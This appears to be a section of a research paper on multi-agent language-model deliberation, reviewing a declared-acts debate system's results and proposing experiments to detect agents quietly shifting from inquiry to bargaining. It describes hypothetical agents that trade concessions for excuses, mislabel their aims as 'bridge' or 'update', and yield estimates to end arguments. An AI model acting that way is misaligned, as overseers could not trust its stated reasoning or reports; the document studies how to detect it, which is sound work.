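Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, makes agents declare what they are doing. The system, Deliberative Collective Intelligence, has four agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash: one frames the problem, one explores options, one challenges and one integrates. Each message states a stance (such as "critical"), an intent (such as testing an assumption) and one of 14 acts: frame, propose, clarify, ask, challenge, extend, reframe, bridge, synthesize, ground, update, recommend, spawn (start a discussion of a sub-problem)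 or recall (bring back its result). The program rejects malformed messages and prompts the agent to try again.

The agents first write proposals separately, then challenge and revise them, and finally score the remaining options. If no option wins clearly and serious objections remain after the last round, a fallback rule determines the choice. Every session therefore ends with a decision, the remaining objections, and the conditions for reopening the decision.

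Prakash compared this system with four simpler ones on 45 tasks, and another Gemini model scored the results from 1 to 10.

| System | All tasks | Hidden profiles | Disagreement | Routine | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 8.84 | 9.25 | 8.87 | 7.88 | 3,809 |
| Four separate answers, a judge picks one | 8.78 | 9.30 | 8.68 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
| Several attempts by one agent | 8.65 | 9.08 | 7.83 | 8.96 | 21,249 |
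| Declared acts | 8.24 | 9.56 | 8.15 | 5.39 | 237,565 |
| Free debate | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.24 | 8.58 | 9,458 |

The system with declared acts used about 62 times as many tokens (words or parts of words) as a single agent and scored lower overall. It beat free debate by 0.95 points on the 40 non-routine tasks, but more than 60% of that advantage came from ten software-design tasks, on which free debate scored only 5.78. On the five tasks built around genuine disagreement, where explicit challenges ought to help most, the system scored no better than free debate.

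The best result, on hidden profiles, is less relevant to information sharing than it seems. The published procedure gives all four agents the same problem, and the single agent also received the whole problem, so the tasks appear to have tested whether agents combine several perspectives rather than whether they reveal facts that only they hold.

Declaring the acts may not have contributed anything. When Prakash let the agents write freely but kept the rest of the procedure, they scored 8.32, slightly above the full system's 8.24. The difference was not significant, and it is hard to interpret because the free-writing score comes from 25 tasks and the full system's score from all 45.

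The system records how each group reached its decision. The fallback rule chose the answer in 51% of sessions, so a reader can tell that the agents in those sessions had not converged. The bridge committee's false but unanimous report would have been easier to doubt with such a record.

But a declared act does not show the agent's aim. An agent with the role of challenger will label its messages "challenge" because its instructions favour that act, and Prakash warns that such agents may soften their objections over time. The example intents are all cooperative, such as connecting ideas or supporting convergence. An agent that wanted to trade 2 millimetres for an excuse would probably declare "bridge", which covers connecting two positions. An agent that gave up its estimate to end the argument could declare "update", just as it would if the evidence had convinced it.

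Declarations would be more informative if they could be tested. The program could require an agent that declares an update to name the evidence that changed its mind. It could then remove that evidence and rerun the discussion several times from the message before the update. If the agent changed its answer just as often without the evidence, the evidence did not cause the change.

### What a vote would have returned

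Before asking why a discussion went wrong, researchers need to know what the agents would have answered without the discussion. The simplest comparison is a majority vote of the answers the agents give separately.

Suppose five agents answer a question with two options, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right. A majority vote is then right 68% of the time. Now suppose their discussion consists only of copying. In each round, every agent adopts the current answer of a randomly chosen member, possibly itself. If three of the five hold the right answer, each agent has a 3 in 5 chance of adopting it, so on average three will hold it in the next round too. The share of right answers is therefore a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, and its average stays at 60% however long the agents talk.

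The vote still becomes less accurate, because random copying destroys some of the independent information that made voting useful. After one round the majority is right 64% of the time. If the agents continue until they are unanimous, they are right 60% of the time, no more often than a single agent. Accuracy falls by eight points in total, even though the agents never bargain, quarrel or flatter each other.

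Discussion can only raise average accuracy if agents move towards right answers more readily than away from them. Pitre and colleagues' groups gained more right answers than they lost, but Wynn and colleagues found a net loss. A loss compared with the vote shows that a discussion did harm, but researchers would have to rule out that agents simply copied one another before blaming a change in the kind of dialogue.

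Prakash's comparison with four separate answers differs slightly from this baseline, because a language model picked the best answer instead of counting votes. Votes are hard to count on open-ended tasks, since four written plans seldom match. Questions with short answers are better for studying shifts because anyone can count the votes.

### Changing the goal and leaving the facts alone

Researchers can save a discussion between agents after any round, change as little as one sentence and continue from there, which nobody can do with the talks of June 1990. Models produce text with some randomness, so each version needs many runs, but the facts and the earlier messages can otherwise be identical in all of them.

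A first experiment would test whether coders can tell inquiry from negotiation. The researchers save the girder discussion after the second round, then tell half the groups to report the thickness that the evidence best supports and the other half to agree on a figure that both departments will sign. Coders read the later rounds without knowing which instruction each group received, and with words copied from the instructions removed. If they can't tell the two sets apart, their labels can't be used to find shifts that nobody announced. If they can, they should code ordinary inquiries in the same way and see whether the later rounds start to resemble the negotiations.

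Changing only the agents' goal partway through a discussion would show what a change of dialogue type looks like in the messages. Chen and colleagues came close to this when they changed the aim of a debate and kept the question the same. But their agents had their aims from the start, and the debates also differed in other rules.

A second set of experiments would examine why an agent concedes. The table shows what to expect of the corrosion agent if it is inquiring, drifting towards whatever others have written, or bargaining.

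| Change | Inquiring | Drifting | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather record says it was dry | Withdraws the 8 | Still moves to 8 | Still offers 8, with another excuse |
| It gains if the reported figure is low | Concedes as before | Concedes as before | Concedes less or asks for more |
| The load agent can give nothing in return | Concedes as before | Concedes as before | Stops conceding |

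The second change is to compare agents with and without a stake. This comparison alone can mislead, because an agent with something to gain may just argue harder for the profitable answer, which would be biased persuasion rather than bargaining. The third change distinguishes the two. The researchers replace the load agent with fixed messages containing the same estimate and evidence, and tell the corrosion agent that these messages will never change. A biased persuader may also act differently when it can't persuade anyone, but only a bargainer's willingness to concede depends on getting something in return. If no agent had been given a stake, a concession that disappears when no return is possible would be strong evidence of a shift to bargaining.

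The same models should also negotiate openly under the same changes, to check that they respond to stakes and returns at all.

These experiments need more runs than most of those described so far. Suppose agents concede in 40% of discussions without a stake and 30% of those with one. Researchers would need about 350 discussions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

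### Checking the labels

Language models would probably do most of the coding, but when an event is rare, most of the messages they flag can be wrong. Suppose 2% of messages contain a real trade, and a model flags 80% of these but also 5% of all other messages. In 1,000 messages it will flag 16 real trades and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of its flags are right. People therefore have to check the messages it flags, and also a sample of the rest to estimate how many trades it missed.

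A second language model is a weaker check than a person because it may share the first model's biases. Prakash had three models score 20 of his outputs, and all three scored free debate lower than the declared acts. Their agreement makes it less likely that one model's biases explain the result, but no person scored the outputs.

Human coders should work separately at first, and the researchers should publish how often the coders agree on inquiry versus negotiation in particular. In the PERSUASIO study, people agreed only slightly about which speaker was more persuasive, at 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most groups of raters still ranked the debaters in nearly the same order, because individual differences average out over thousands of comparisons. Agreement that low would not be good enough for finding the round in which one committee began to bargain, since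 only a few coders will ever read that round.

The second set of experiments depends less on human coders, because a program can record the thickness an agent accepts. Researchers could run those experiments first, then have people read only the discussions in which removing the evidence or the possibility of a return changed the accepted thickness.
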